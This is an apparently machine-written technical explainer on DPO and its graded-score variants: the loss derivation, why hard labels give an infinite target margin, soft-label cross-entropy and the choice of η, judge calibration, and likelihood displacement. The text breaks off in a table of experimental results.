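# Direct preference optimisation with graded scores: the reward-aware variants of DPO

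## How DPO works, and what a better-or-worse label leaves out

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label marking the better answer in each pair. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, presented it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both methods fit a model to people's preferences without letting it drift too far from where it started, but DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO spread quickly, and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron-4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant.

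At first, people made the labels by comparing two answers and picking one. Lambert notes that most of the popular preference datasets are now synthetic. A strong language model rates other models' answers, and the ratings determine which answer is labelled better. These ratings are often numbers, but standard DPO uses only the resulting label. The reward-aware variants of DPO also use the numbers in the training loss.

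### The objective

For a given prompt *x*, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer *y*. Researchers call this distribution the policy, π(*y*|*x*), a term from reinforcement learning. Before training on preferences, developers usually train the model to reproduce good example answers token by token, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model serves as the reference policy, π_ref.

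Something also has to score the answers. Classic RLHF uses a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). It is often the fine-tuned model with one extra layer on top. A language model prompted to grade answers can also provide the score, as can a program that checks a sum or runs code. We call any of these a "judge".

RLHF looks for the policy that earns a high reward while staying close to the reference policy:

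$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of answers sampled from the policy. The second is a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. We can estimate it by sampling many answers from the policy, computing the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's for each answer, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, and it grows when the policy often produces answers that were improbable under the reference. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty per unit of divergence.

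Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those in its training data, so a policy that produces answers unlike these may get high scores that don't reflect their quality. Without the penalty, the policy may also end up producing only a handful of high-reward answers. RLHF pursues the objective by sampling answers, scoring them and adjusting the policy, most often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), PPO requires four models in memory at once, while DPO requires two.

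### From the objective to a loss

The objective has an exact solution, and DPO rests on it. Lambert works through the algebra line by line. Since the KL divergence is itself an average over answers sampled from the policy, both terms fit under one average. Dividing by β and flipping the sign turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

$$\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\;=\;\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}$$

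The denominator on the right is nearly a probability distribution over answers. Its only defect is that it does not sum to one. Call its sum over all answers *Z*(*x*) and divide by it. What remains is the KL divergence between π and the corrected distribution, minus log *Z*(*x*), which does not depend on π at all. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is the corrected distribution itself:

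$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big)$$

The optimal policy is the reference policy with every answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β. If one answer's reward exceeds another's by 2 and β is 0.5, the odds of the better answer over the other rise by a factor of e⁴, about 55. If β is 2, the factor is only e, about 2.7.

Nobody can compute this policy directly, because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues got round the problem by running the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

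$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Any policy therefore has a reward function for which it is the best policy. The first term on the right, the implicit reward, is β times the log of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. The second term is unknown, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons between those answers.

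To see why, one more ingredient is needed, a rule that connects rewards to choices. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, makes the probability of preferring one answer depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\,|\,x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The function σ is the logistic function. A reward difference of 0 gives a probability of one half, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 9 gives 0.9999. Substitute the backwards formula for both rewards, and the β log *Z*(*x*) terms cancel in the subtraction. What survives is the difference between two implicit rewards, the model margin. With *y_w* for the better answer, *y_l* for the worse and π_θ for the policy in training,

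$$m=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

Training then follows the usual recipe of maximum likelihood: make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(m)=\log\big(1+e^{-m}\big)$$

and the full loss averages this over the dataset. Everything in it is a probability that the two models can compute for an answer already on file.

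Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, study what happens to DPO when the Bradley–Terry assumption fails. The log-odds of a preference are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the opposite preference. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer one underlying reward, so the log-odds for *y*₁ over *y*₂, *y*₂ over *y*₃ and *y*₃ over *y*₁ must add up to zero. People's choices need not obey this, even when they rank the three answers consistently, and a bigger model does not remove the resulting error. If a judge gives each answer its own score, the score gaps between the three pairs do add up to zero, so preferences whose log-odds are proportional to the score gap fit the Bradley–Terry model by construction.

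### A target at infinity

The gradient of the DPO loss raises the log-probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one, and it multiplies both changes by a weight, σ(−*m*). The weight is close to 1 when the policy's implicit reward is much higher for the worse answer, one half when the two rewards are equal, and close to 0 when the reward is much higher for the better answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weight.

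DPO weights each preference pair by σ(−*m*), which depends on how far the policy has already moved on that pair. Lambert is also right that DPO treats every pair with equal weight, in the sense that the weight doesn't depend on how much better the preferred answer was.

Nor does anything in the loss mark a point at which the policy has moved far enough. Here are the loss and the weight for a single pair at several model margins, with the change each margin implies in the odds between the two answers when β is 0.5:

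| Model margin | Loss | Weight σ(−*m*) | Odds moved from the reference by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 | 55 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 22,000 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 485 million |

The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin *m* grows and never reaches a minimum, because its slope, −σ(−*m*), is negative for every finite margin. Since the better answer's probability cannot exceed 1, the margin can grow without limit only if the worse answer's probability approaches zero.

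DPO is derived from an objective whose optimal policy π*, for any finite reward, leaves some probability on every answer that the reference policy could produce, with β controlling how much. But when the label is certain, the DPO loss is lowest when the rejected answer has zero probability, whatever β is. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) states that the Bradley–Terry reward is undefined when preferences are deterministic, and that DPO then overfits the data and ignores the KL term. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) also describes DPO as prone to overfitting in this situation, and presents identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a remedy. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared error around a fixed target margin. This gives the loss a minimum at a finite margin, but the target is the same for every pair.

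In practice the margin never reaches infinity, because a pair's weight in the gradient shrinks as its margin grows, the learning rate is small, developers stop after one or a few epochs, and thousands of other pairs affect the same parameters. None of these limits depends on the quality of the two answers. How far a given pair moves the policy depends instead on the training schedule and on how easily the network can distinguish the two texts.

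### What LLM-jp-4 did with its scores

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of openly documented Japanese language models. One has 8 billion parameters, and the other has 32 billion, of which about 4 billion are active for any token. After pre-training, the team aligned both models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by DPO, without reinforcement learning.

To build the preference data, the team sampled four answers to each prompt from the fine-tuned model and had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, score them. For most prompts, the judge gave an integer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, which covered qualities such as relevance, correctness and depth. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one, with up to two rejected answers allowed if there was a tie for lowest. The team kept a pair only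 if the best score was above 6 and the gap between the two scores was at least 2. Safety prompts were scored from 1 to 5, and their pairs needed a best score above 3 and a gap of at least 1. Finally, the team dropped any pair in which one answer was more than one and a half times as long as the other, because the model might otherwise learn to write at the length the judge favoured. That left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger. The team then ran DPO for two epochs, with β set to 0.5 and the fine-tuned model as the reference policy.

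Two pairs can both pass the helpfulness rule with very different score gaps. In pair A, the judge scored a decent answer 7 and a mediocre one 5. In pair B, it scored an excellent answer 10 and a useless one 1, which is about the widest gap the scale allows. Both pairs enter the DPO loss in the same form, as a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer.

At the first training step the policy and the reference policy are the same model, so both margins are 0, both losses are 0.693 and both weights are one half. The two updates differ only because the texts differ, not because of the scores. From then on, the loss is still the same function of the margin for both pairs. Twenty-six combinations of scores, with gaps from 2 to 9, satisfy the helpfulness rule, and all of them produce the same label.

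The scores affect only which pairs the thresholds keep. A pair scored 8 and 7 drops out because the scores are too close, and a pair scored 6 and 1 drops out because even its better answer is not very good. So we know that any pair in the final dataset has a gap of at least 2.

This is defensible because the filter is simple and removes the pairs the judge was most likely to have got wrong. Lambert also thinks the choice among DPO-like algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data. The defence is weaker for a pair like A, which only just passes the filter. A judge that gives 7 and 5 on one reading could plausibly give 6 and 6 on another, whereas scores of 10 and 1 are unlikely to change order. Xiao and colleagues describe DPO as highly sensitive to noisy labels because the policy overfits the pairs it has. If pair A is in the wrong order, training pushes the policy towards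 the worse response as far as it would push it towards the better one in pair B.

### Sampled labels and highest-score labels

One defence of DPO is that a better-or-worse label never recorded the size of the difference, and that the method works without it. Whether this defence holds depends on where the label came from.

Rafailov and colleagues assumed that the labels were random draws from the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Under that assumption the worse answer sometimes wins, and the log-odds of the better answer winning, estimated over many draws, give the reward gap. Suppose one point on the judge's scale is worth one unit of reward. Pair A then has a reward gap of 2, and its worse answer would win 12 comparisons in 100. Pair B has a gap of 9, and its worse answer would win about one comparison in 8,100. Wills and colleagues state that the margin that minimises the expected logistic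 loss is the log-odds of the preference, which is finite for any probability strictly between 0 and 1. So with sampled labels the DPO loss has its minimum at a finite margin equal to the reward gap, which is 2 for pair A and 9 for pair B.

Recovering the gap takes many draws, though, especially when the gap is large. The standard error of log-odds estimated from *n* draws is roughly 1/√(*n p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the more common outcome. Estimating the gap to within a quarter of a point takes about 150 draws for pair A and about 130,000 for pair B, because almost every draw for pair B has the same outcome.

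Real datasets have a single label for each of many pairs, rather than many labels for one pair, so the policy has to combine what it learns across pairs. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), how efficiently this works depends on the margin between the answers in a pair and on connectivity, meaning how well the comparisons link the answers to one another. Connectivity is low when each prompt contributes little more than a comparison between its top and bottom answers.

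The same paper warns that labels from AI systems need not come from a random process with hidden scores behind it. LLM-jp-4's labels do not, because they mark whichever answer the judge scored higher. Given the scores, the better answer wins with probability 1 in both pair A and pair B. By the result of Wills and colleagues, the log-odds are then infinite for both pairs, so both have the same infinite target. Collecting more labels does not help, because the same answer wins every time.

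If every score is replaced by its square, the scale runs from 1 to 100. The gap in pair A grows from 2 to 24 and the gap in pair B from 9 to 99, but every highest-score label stays the same. This is true of any transformation that preserves the order of the scores, so it is impossible to tell from the labels alone which of these scales the judge used.

The trained model can still pick up some trace of the score gap's size. A network may separate a blatantly bad answer from a good one more easily than two similar answers, and so end up with a larger margin on pair B. If a judge's scores vary between readings, repeated runs would also sometimes reverse its preference, more often on pair A. But neither effect is the score gap itself, because the first reflects how the network generalises and the second measures the judge's inconsistency.

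The difference between the two kinds of label appeared in practice before DPO existed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a policy optimises too hard against an imperfect reward model. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.

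The smaller models were miscalibrated because the labels left out how confident the gold model was. Gao and colleagues corrected this afterwards by rescaling each model's outputs to fit a validation set of soft labels, which give a probability between 0 and 1 rather than just a winner. They could do this only because the gold scores were still available. The correction was also limited, since rescaling widens or narrows all of a model's gaps together and cannot widen pair B's while narrowing pair A's. They had also tried drawing the labels at random from the gold model's probabilities, but the results were noisier. A pipeline that still has its judge's scores can train on the probabilities themselves, which avoids the noise and preserves the information about the size of each gap.

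## Turning two scores into a probability and a loss

A hard label records only which answer won. To keep the size of the judge's score gap as well, developers can use a soft label, which is the probability that the first answer is better. The Bradley–Terry model already turns a difference in reward into such a probability, so it can do the same for a score gap.

### The recipe

Suppose the judge gives answer *y*₁ the score *s*₁ and answer *y*₂ the lower score *s*₂. Multiply the gap by a positive constant η and apply the logistic function:

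$$p=\sigma\big(\eta\,(s_1-s_2)\big)$$

A point on a judge's scale does not correspond to a fixed probability, so the constant η sets the conversion. The resulting probability, *p*, is the soft label.

The policy makes its own prediction about the same pair, σ(*m*), where *m* is the model margin for *y*₁ over *y*₂. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the soft label and this prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{soft}}=-\,p\,\log\sigma(m)\;-\;(1-p)\,\log\sigma(-m)$$

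The first term is the DPO loss for the pair in the judge's order, with weight *p*. The second is the DPO loss for the pair in the opposite order, with weight 1 − *p*. If *p* is 1, the second term is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO.

A little algebra shows what the second term does. Since log σ(−*m*) equals log σ(*m*) − *m*, the loss is also

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{soft}}=\log\big(1+e^{-m}\big)+(1-p)\,m$$

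This is the DPO loss plus (1 − *p*) times the margin. As the margin grows, the DPO term flattens towards zero while the second term rises at a constant rate, so the total must start to rise at some finite margin.

To find that margin, split the cross-entropy into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{soft}}=\underbrace{p\log\frac{p}{\sigma(m)}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\sigma(m)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\sigma(m))}\;+\;\underbrace{\big[-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)\big]}_{\text{entropy of the soft label}}$$

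The entropy depends only on the judge's scores, so training cannot change it. What training can reduce is the KL divergence from the target probability to the model's probability, and that reaches zero only when σ(*m*) = *p*. Because *p* is itself the logistic function of η times the score gap, the minimum lies at

$$m=\eta\,(s_1-s_2)$$

Training pushes the model margin towards the judge's score gap, rescaled by η, and no further. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a family of losses that measure the distance between the margin and this target in different ways. NVIDIA used the KL version for Nemotron-4 340B. In this family, DPO is the special case in which the target gap is infinite.

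The gradient is just as simple. The slope of −log σ(*m*) is −(1 − σ(*m*)), and the slope of −log σ(−*m*) is σ(*m*). Weighting these by *p* and 1 − *p* and adding them gives σ(*m*) − *p*. A step of gradient descent therefore raises the log-probability of *y*₁ and lowers that of *y*₂ in proportion to

$$p-\sigma(m)\qquad\text{where DPO has}\qquad 1-\sigma(m)$$

We can call this quantity the force on the pair. It is always positive under DPO, but with a soft label it is positive below the target, zero at the target and negative above it.

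### Two pairs with numbers

The table applies the soft-label loss to pair A, which the judge scored 7 and 5, and pair B, which it scored 10 and 1, at two values of η. The last three rows give the force when the model margin is 1, where σ(*m*) is 0.731.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 2 | 9 |
| Soft label at η = 1 | 0.881 | 0.9999 |
| Soft label at η = 0.25 | 0.622 | 0.905 |
| Target margin at η = 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
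| Force at margin 1, DPO | +0.269 | +0.269 |
| Force at margin 1, soft label, η = 1 | +0.150 | +0.269 |
| Force at margin 1, soft label, η = 0.25 | −0.109 | +0.174 |

DPO pushes both pairs apart equally hard. With η at 0.25, the soft-label loss still pushes pair B apart, but it pulls pair A back together because pair A's margin of 1 is twice the 0.5 that a two-point gap warrants. Training still favours the better answer in pair A, but reduces the policy's lead for it from 1 towards 0.5.

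Randomly drawn hard labels give the same force on average, but much less steadily. If pair A's label favoured the better answer with probability 0.622, DPO would push the two answers apart with force 0.269 in about 62 draws out of 100 and pull them together with force 0.731 in the other 38. The average is −0.109, the same as the force from the soft label.

### Choosing η

On a scale from 1 to 100, most gaps would be about ten times as wide as on a scale from 1 to 10, so η would have to be about a tenth as large to give the same soft labels. A pipeline that mixes scales therefore needs more than one value of η. In LLM-jp-4, for instance, the widest possible gap on the five-point safety scale, between a dangerous answer and a perfectly safe one, was 4. At η = 0.25 that gap gives a soft label of 0.731, so such a pair would count for less than pair B only because the safety scale is shorter.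 An η of about 0.56 for the safety prompts would give that gap the same soft label as the widest gap on the scale from 1 to 10.

The logistic function adds another difficulty, because it maps large gaps to nearly equal probabilities. At η = 1, a gap of 5 gives a soft label of 0.993 and a gap of 9 gives 0.9999. The target margins are still 5 and 9, but the forces at margin 1 are almost the same, 0.262 and 0.269. DPO's force is also 0.269, so for pair B a soft label at η = 1 has almost the same effect as a hard label. If the policy overshot the target margin, the force pulling it back could not exceed 1 − *p*, which is about 0.0001 here. At η = 0.25, the same two gaps give soft labels of 0.777 and 0.905, and forces of 0.046 and 0.174 at margin 1.

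Making η very small doesn't help either, unless β changes with it. At η = 0.01 even pair B gets a soft label of only 0.522, and its target margin is 0.09. How far the policy then moves depends on β. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, give a formula for where DPO should ideally end up when a preference has a known probability *p*:

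$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The soft label's odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal e raised to η times the score gap, so substituting them turns the last factor into e raised to (η/β) times the gap. With β at 0.5, as in LLM-jp-4, and η at 0.25, the odds between the two answers change by a factor of 2.7 for pair A and 90 for pair B. With η at 1, the factors are 55 and about 66 million.

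The final policy therefore depends only on the ratio η/β. If it fits every pair exactly, it also matches the optimal policy of the RLHF objective on those pairs, with η times the judge's score as the reward. Halving both η and β leaves the final policy unchanged but moves all the soft labels closer to one half. The logistic curve is almost straight there, so wide gaps of different sizes still get clearly different labels, and the loss behaves much like a squared error between the model margin and the rescaled gap.

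A developer can tune η by hand or fit it to data. If people have compared the answers in a few thousand of the judge's pairs, η can be estimated as the coefficient in a logistic regression of their choices on the score gap. For example, if they agreed with the judge on 73 per cent of the pairs with a gap of 4, those pairs suggest an η of about 0.25, since σ(0.25 × 4) is 0.731. Using a single η assumes that the log-odds rise in proportion to the gap across the whole scale. If people find the difference between 3 and 5 much more obvious than the difference between 8 and 10, no single value will fit both.

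### One soft label for every pair

The simplest soft-label method, conservative DPO (cDPO), does not use scores. Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, proposed it in a 2023 note. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, explains that some preference labels are reversed, so if this happens with a small probability ε, the target for the labelled winner should be 1 − ε instead of 1. The loss is the cross-entropy above with *p* fixed at 1 − ε.

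With ε at 0.1, every pair has a target of 0.9 and a target margin of log 9, or about 2.2. At margin 1 the force is 0.169 on both pair A and pair B, and past 2.2 it turns negative for both. Sun and colleagues therefore list cDPO as the case in which a constant replaces the score gap. Unlike DPO, cDPO gives the policy a margin at which to stop, but that margin is the same whether the chosen response scored slightly higher than the rejected one or much higher.

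A uniform ε also applies the same error rate to every pair, although wrong labels are probably more common among close pairs. If one label in ten is wrong overall, the rate might be 20 per cent for close pairs like A and nearly zero for clear ones like B. A target of 0.9 would then be too high for the close pairs and too low for the clear ones.

Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, asked how large ε should be for each pair when only one hard label is on record. Suppose *q* is the true probability that the first answer wins. Without smoothing, the gradient from a single label is right on average but varies a great deal from one draw to the next. When ε is one half, the gradient does not vary at all, because the label has no influence. They found that the expected squared error is smallest when ε is 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.18 when *q* is 0.9 and 0.48 when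 *q* is 0.6, so close comparisons need far more smoothing than clear ones.

The value of *q* is unknown when each prompt appears only once or a few times. Huang and colleagues work around this by grouping pairs according to the policy's confidence in them and keeping a running count of how often the recorded label contradicts the policy in each group. They use that frequency as the group's smoothing value. *RE-PO*, a method from 2026, also estimates label reliability from the training data, by alternating between inferring how likely each label is to be correct and retraining with the labels reweighted. These methods make sense for human labels without scores, but a pipeline with a scoring judge can compute a different target for each pair directly from the scores.

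### From a judge to a probability

If the judge is a reward model, the Bradley–Terry conversion is the natural way to obtain *p*. Developers usually train reward models with the same logistic loss that DPO borrows, so the difference between two scores already estimates the log-odds, and η = 1 is a sensible starting point.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, list three ways to get a soft label from a language model. One is to ask it the same question repeatedly and average its votes. But ten votes can only give multiples of 0.1, and a unanimous vote gives a soft label of 1, which brings back the infinite target. Pairs like B would mostly get that label. The votes also measure how consistent the model is, which need not reflect how much better one answer is. At a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always chooses its most probable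 next token, every vote would be the same.

Another way is to ask the judge for a number. It can give a preference score for the pair, or it can grade each answer separately, as LLM-jp-4's judge did, and leave the conversion to η. Separate grades suit the Bradley–Terry model, but they are coarse. On a ten-point integer scale, the gap between two grades can take only nine nonzero sizes, and answers of slightly different quality will often tie.

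The remaining option uses the probabilities that the judge assigns to its possible replies, as in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024). The researchers gave Google's language model PaLM 2-L a prompt and two numbered answers, followed by a statement giving the number of the preferable answer. They then took the log-probabilities of the two number tokens and normalised them into probabilities that add up to 1. Because language models tend to favour an answer for its position, the researchers repeated the procedure with the answers swapped and averaged the results. If the judge gives an answer 0.9 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, its soft label is 0.75.

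This method needs only two passes through the judge and yields a finely graded number, but it works only where the developer can see token probabilities. It produces a probability directly, without η, which amounts to setting η = 1 and trusting the judge's log-odds without rescaling them. Because the judge compares answers two at a time, its log-odds for A over B and B over C need not add up to its log-odds for A over C.

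### How the soft-label loss has performed

The same 2024 paper tested these labels in training, and the results count against the soft-label loss. The researchers trained PaLM 2-XS, a smaller model, with DPO, with the cross-entropy loss on soft labels (which they also call cDPO, although *p* varies from pair to pair), and with their own loss, GDPO. On a dataset of everyday plans, such as the steps for going to see a film, the judge preferred the DPO model's plans to PaLM 2-L's 83 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the soft-label model and 85 per cent for GDPO. Against GPT-4's plans, the soft-label model won 36 per cent of comparisons and the DPO model 66 per cent. When the researchers removed the pairs with confident labels, leaving mostly close calls, the soft-label model's win rate against PaLM 2-L fell to 69 per cent, while DPO's rose slightly to 85. On summarisation and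 on conversations about harmless behaviour, DPO and the soft-label loss were within half a percentage point of each other against PaLM 2-L.

GDPO instead multiplies the model margin by 2*p* − 1 inside the ordinary DPO loss, where *p* is the soft label. A pair with a soft label of one half therefore contributes nothing, and a pair with a label near 1 contributes almost what it would under DPO. At η = 0.25 and margin 1, the GDPO force is +0.108 on pair A and +0.249 on pair B. Both forces remain positive at any finite margin, so GDPO weakens the push on close pairs but doesn't set a margin at which it stops.

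The soft-label model did learn the preferences. When the researchers used the trained policies to predict which of two plans the judge would prefer, the soft-label policy had the best average accuracy. DPO's accuracy fell from 94 per cent on plans like those in its training data to 62 per cent on pairs involving GPT-4's plans. The researchers argue that fitting preference probabilities and writing good text are different goals. They illustrate this with a toy problem of 100 possible actions, in which the training data had a peak among low-reward actions. The soft-label loss recovered the reward accurately, but the resulting policy still had its highest peak in the low-reward region, so a system that always outputs the most probable action would choose badly.

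But the optimal policy under the RLHF objective is of that kind, because it only reweights the reference policy. If the reference has a tall enough peak in a poor region, the peak survives. A smaller β, or a larger η, would shift the peak towards better actions. DPO's infinite target overrides the reference policy by an amount nobody chose, and in these experiments that helped. The comparison therefore reflects the strength of training as well as the shape of the loss, and how much weight it deserves depends on how well β was tuned for each method. The same model, PaLM 2-L, supplied the labels and decided the wins, so a policy that moves further towards responses PaLM 2-L rates highly will do well whether or not people would agree.

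The paper also objects that a soft label of one half causes needless updates, since it forces two equally good answers to have balanced likelihoods. Chen and colleagues' formula shows that this isn't quite what happens. When *p* is one half, the last factor is 1, so the label pulls the policy towards the reference policy's ratio between the two answers. If the reference policy is ten times as likely to write one as the other, the ideal policy is too.

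Chen and colleagues have experimental evidence that close pairs are useful if the loss treats them as ties. For Chinese-to-English translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, giving about 16,000 pairs of each kind. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the marginally better translation as the winner, made translations worse at nearly every distance from the reference policy. When they extended the Bradley–Terry model to include a probability for ties, adding the tied pairs did not cause this loss in quality, and the policy stayed closer to the reference. Their losses for ties are not the soft-label cross-entropy, but they drive the margin of a tied pair to zero, as a soft label of one half would. With soft labels there is therefore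 less reason to discard close pairs, as LLM-jp-4's filter did.

### Calibration

A soft label is only as accurate as the probability it is based on. A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies. For example, among the pairs where it gives the first answer a 0.8 probability of being better, the first answer should be better in 80 per cent. Checking this requires an outside standard for which answer is better, usually the majority view of human raters.

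Soft labels depend on the judge's calibration as well as its accuracy. Suppose two judges both pick the right answer 80 per cent of the time, but one always gives its choice a probability of 0.8 and the other always gives 0.99. Their hard labels are equally good, but only the first judge's soft labels are calibrated. The target margin is 1.4 with the first judge and 4.6 with the second. If β is 0.5, the policy moves the odds between the answers by a factor of 16 with the first judge and 9,801 with the second. An overconfident judge therefore makes the soft-label loss behave much more like DPO.

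Language-model judges seem to produce labels near the extreme. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* reports that most of PaLM 2-L's soft labels on popular preference datasets fell between 0.95 and 1. Many pairs in those datasets may be easy, so these labels aren't necessarily overconfident. The researchers also built pairs that were closer in quality, and many of those labels fell between 0.7 and 0.9, so the judge's probabilities did respond to difficulty. But the distribution of labels can't show whether answers labelled 0.97 are better 97 times in 100.

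More recent work gives reasons for caution, but its experiments are of little use for estimating how large a judge's errors are likely to be. Kim and colleagues argue that errors by reward models and language-model judges persist however much data developers collect. Their remedy makes the loss less sensitive to errors in the soft labels. To test it, they took a reward model's Bradley–Terry probabilities as the truth and blended each one with the probability of the reverse preference. If the reverse makes up 10 per cent of the blend, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.82. Blending always moves a label towards one half, so the test simulates an underconfident judge but not an overconfident one. Sun and colleagues define a reward model's scores as the ground truth, both for labelling the training pairs and for grading the results. This allows a clean comparison of losses, but it assumes that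 the judge makes no errors. *RE-PO* instead assumes that large preference datasets contain substantial label noise, and tries to infer which labels are wrong.

Developers can check a judge's calibration by collecting human verdicts on a sample of pairs like those in the training set, grouping the pairs by the judge's probability, and comparing that probability with the rate of human agreement in each group. If the judge is too confident by the same proportion throughout, lowering η corrects this, much as Gao and colleagues corrected their reward models by rescaling the outputs. When the probability comes from the judge's token probabilities, the equivalent correction is to multiply its log-odds by a constant below 1. Neither correction can reverse a preference. If the judge scores a long, padded answer above a short, correct one, every positive η leaves the padded answer ahead, and a smaller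 η only reduces the margin by which the policy learns to favour it.

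## Why a small supervised term is added

For each pair of answers, the DPO loss and the soft-label loss depend on the policy only through the model margin. This margin is β times the difference between the two answers' log-ratios, where an answer's log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The losses therefore control the difference between the log-ratios, but not whether both are high or both are low.

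Suppose β is 0.5 and η is 1, so that pair A, with its score gap of 2, has a target margin of 2. Log-ratios of +2 for the better answer and −2 for the worse one differ by 4, which gives that margin, and the better answer is about seven times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Log-ratios of −8 and −12 also differ by 4, but the better answer is then about 3,000 times less likely than it was under the reference policy. The soft-label loss is at its minimum in both cases, so it limits the difference between the log-ratios but does not restore the better answer's probability once both answers have become less likely.

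The lost probability has to go to other answers. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers, *a*, *b* and *c*, in descending order of quality. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the dataset contains one pair, which marks *a* as better than *b*. The DPO loss is lowest whenever *b* has zero probability, so a policy that writes *a* half the time and *c* the other half has the same loss as a policy that always writes *a*. In RLHF, the policy would sample *c* during training, the reward model would score it, and the KL penalty would apply to it. DPO only computes probabilities for answers in the dataset, which doesn't include *c*.

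### Both answers become less likely

In practice, DPO tends to push the probabilities of both answers towards zero, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on this. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues named the fall in the better answer's probability "likelihood displacement" and worked out when it occurs.

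DPO pushes the better answer up and the worse one down through the same network parameters. Write *g_w* and *g_l* for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. After a very small training step on one pair, the better answer's log-probability changes in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l$$

The first term is the effect of raising the better answer's log-probability. The second is the side effect of lowering the worse answer's, and it is large when the same parameters support both answers. If *g_w* were 1 and *g_l* were 1.5, the better answer's log-probability would fall by 0.5 and the worse answer's by 0.75. The difference would still grow by 0.25, so the loss would decrease.

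Razin and colleagues first tested this on the simplest case they could construct. They asked a model whether it agreed with a statement and allowed a one-token reply. After supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt with one pair of tokens. The table gives the preferred token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten runs.

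| Model | Preference trained | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
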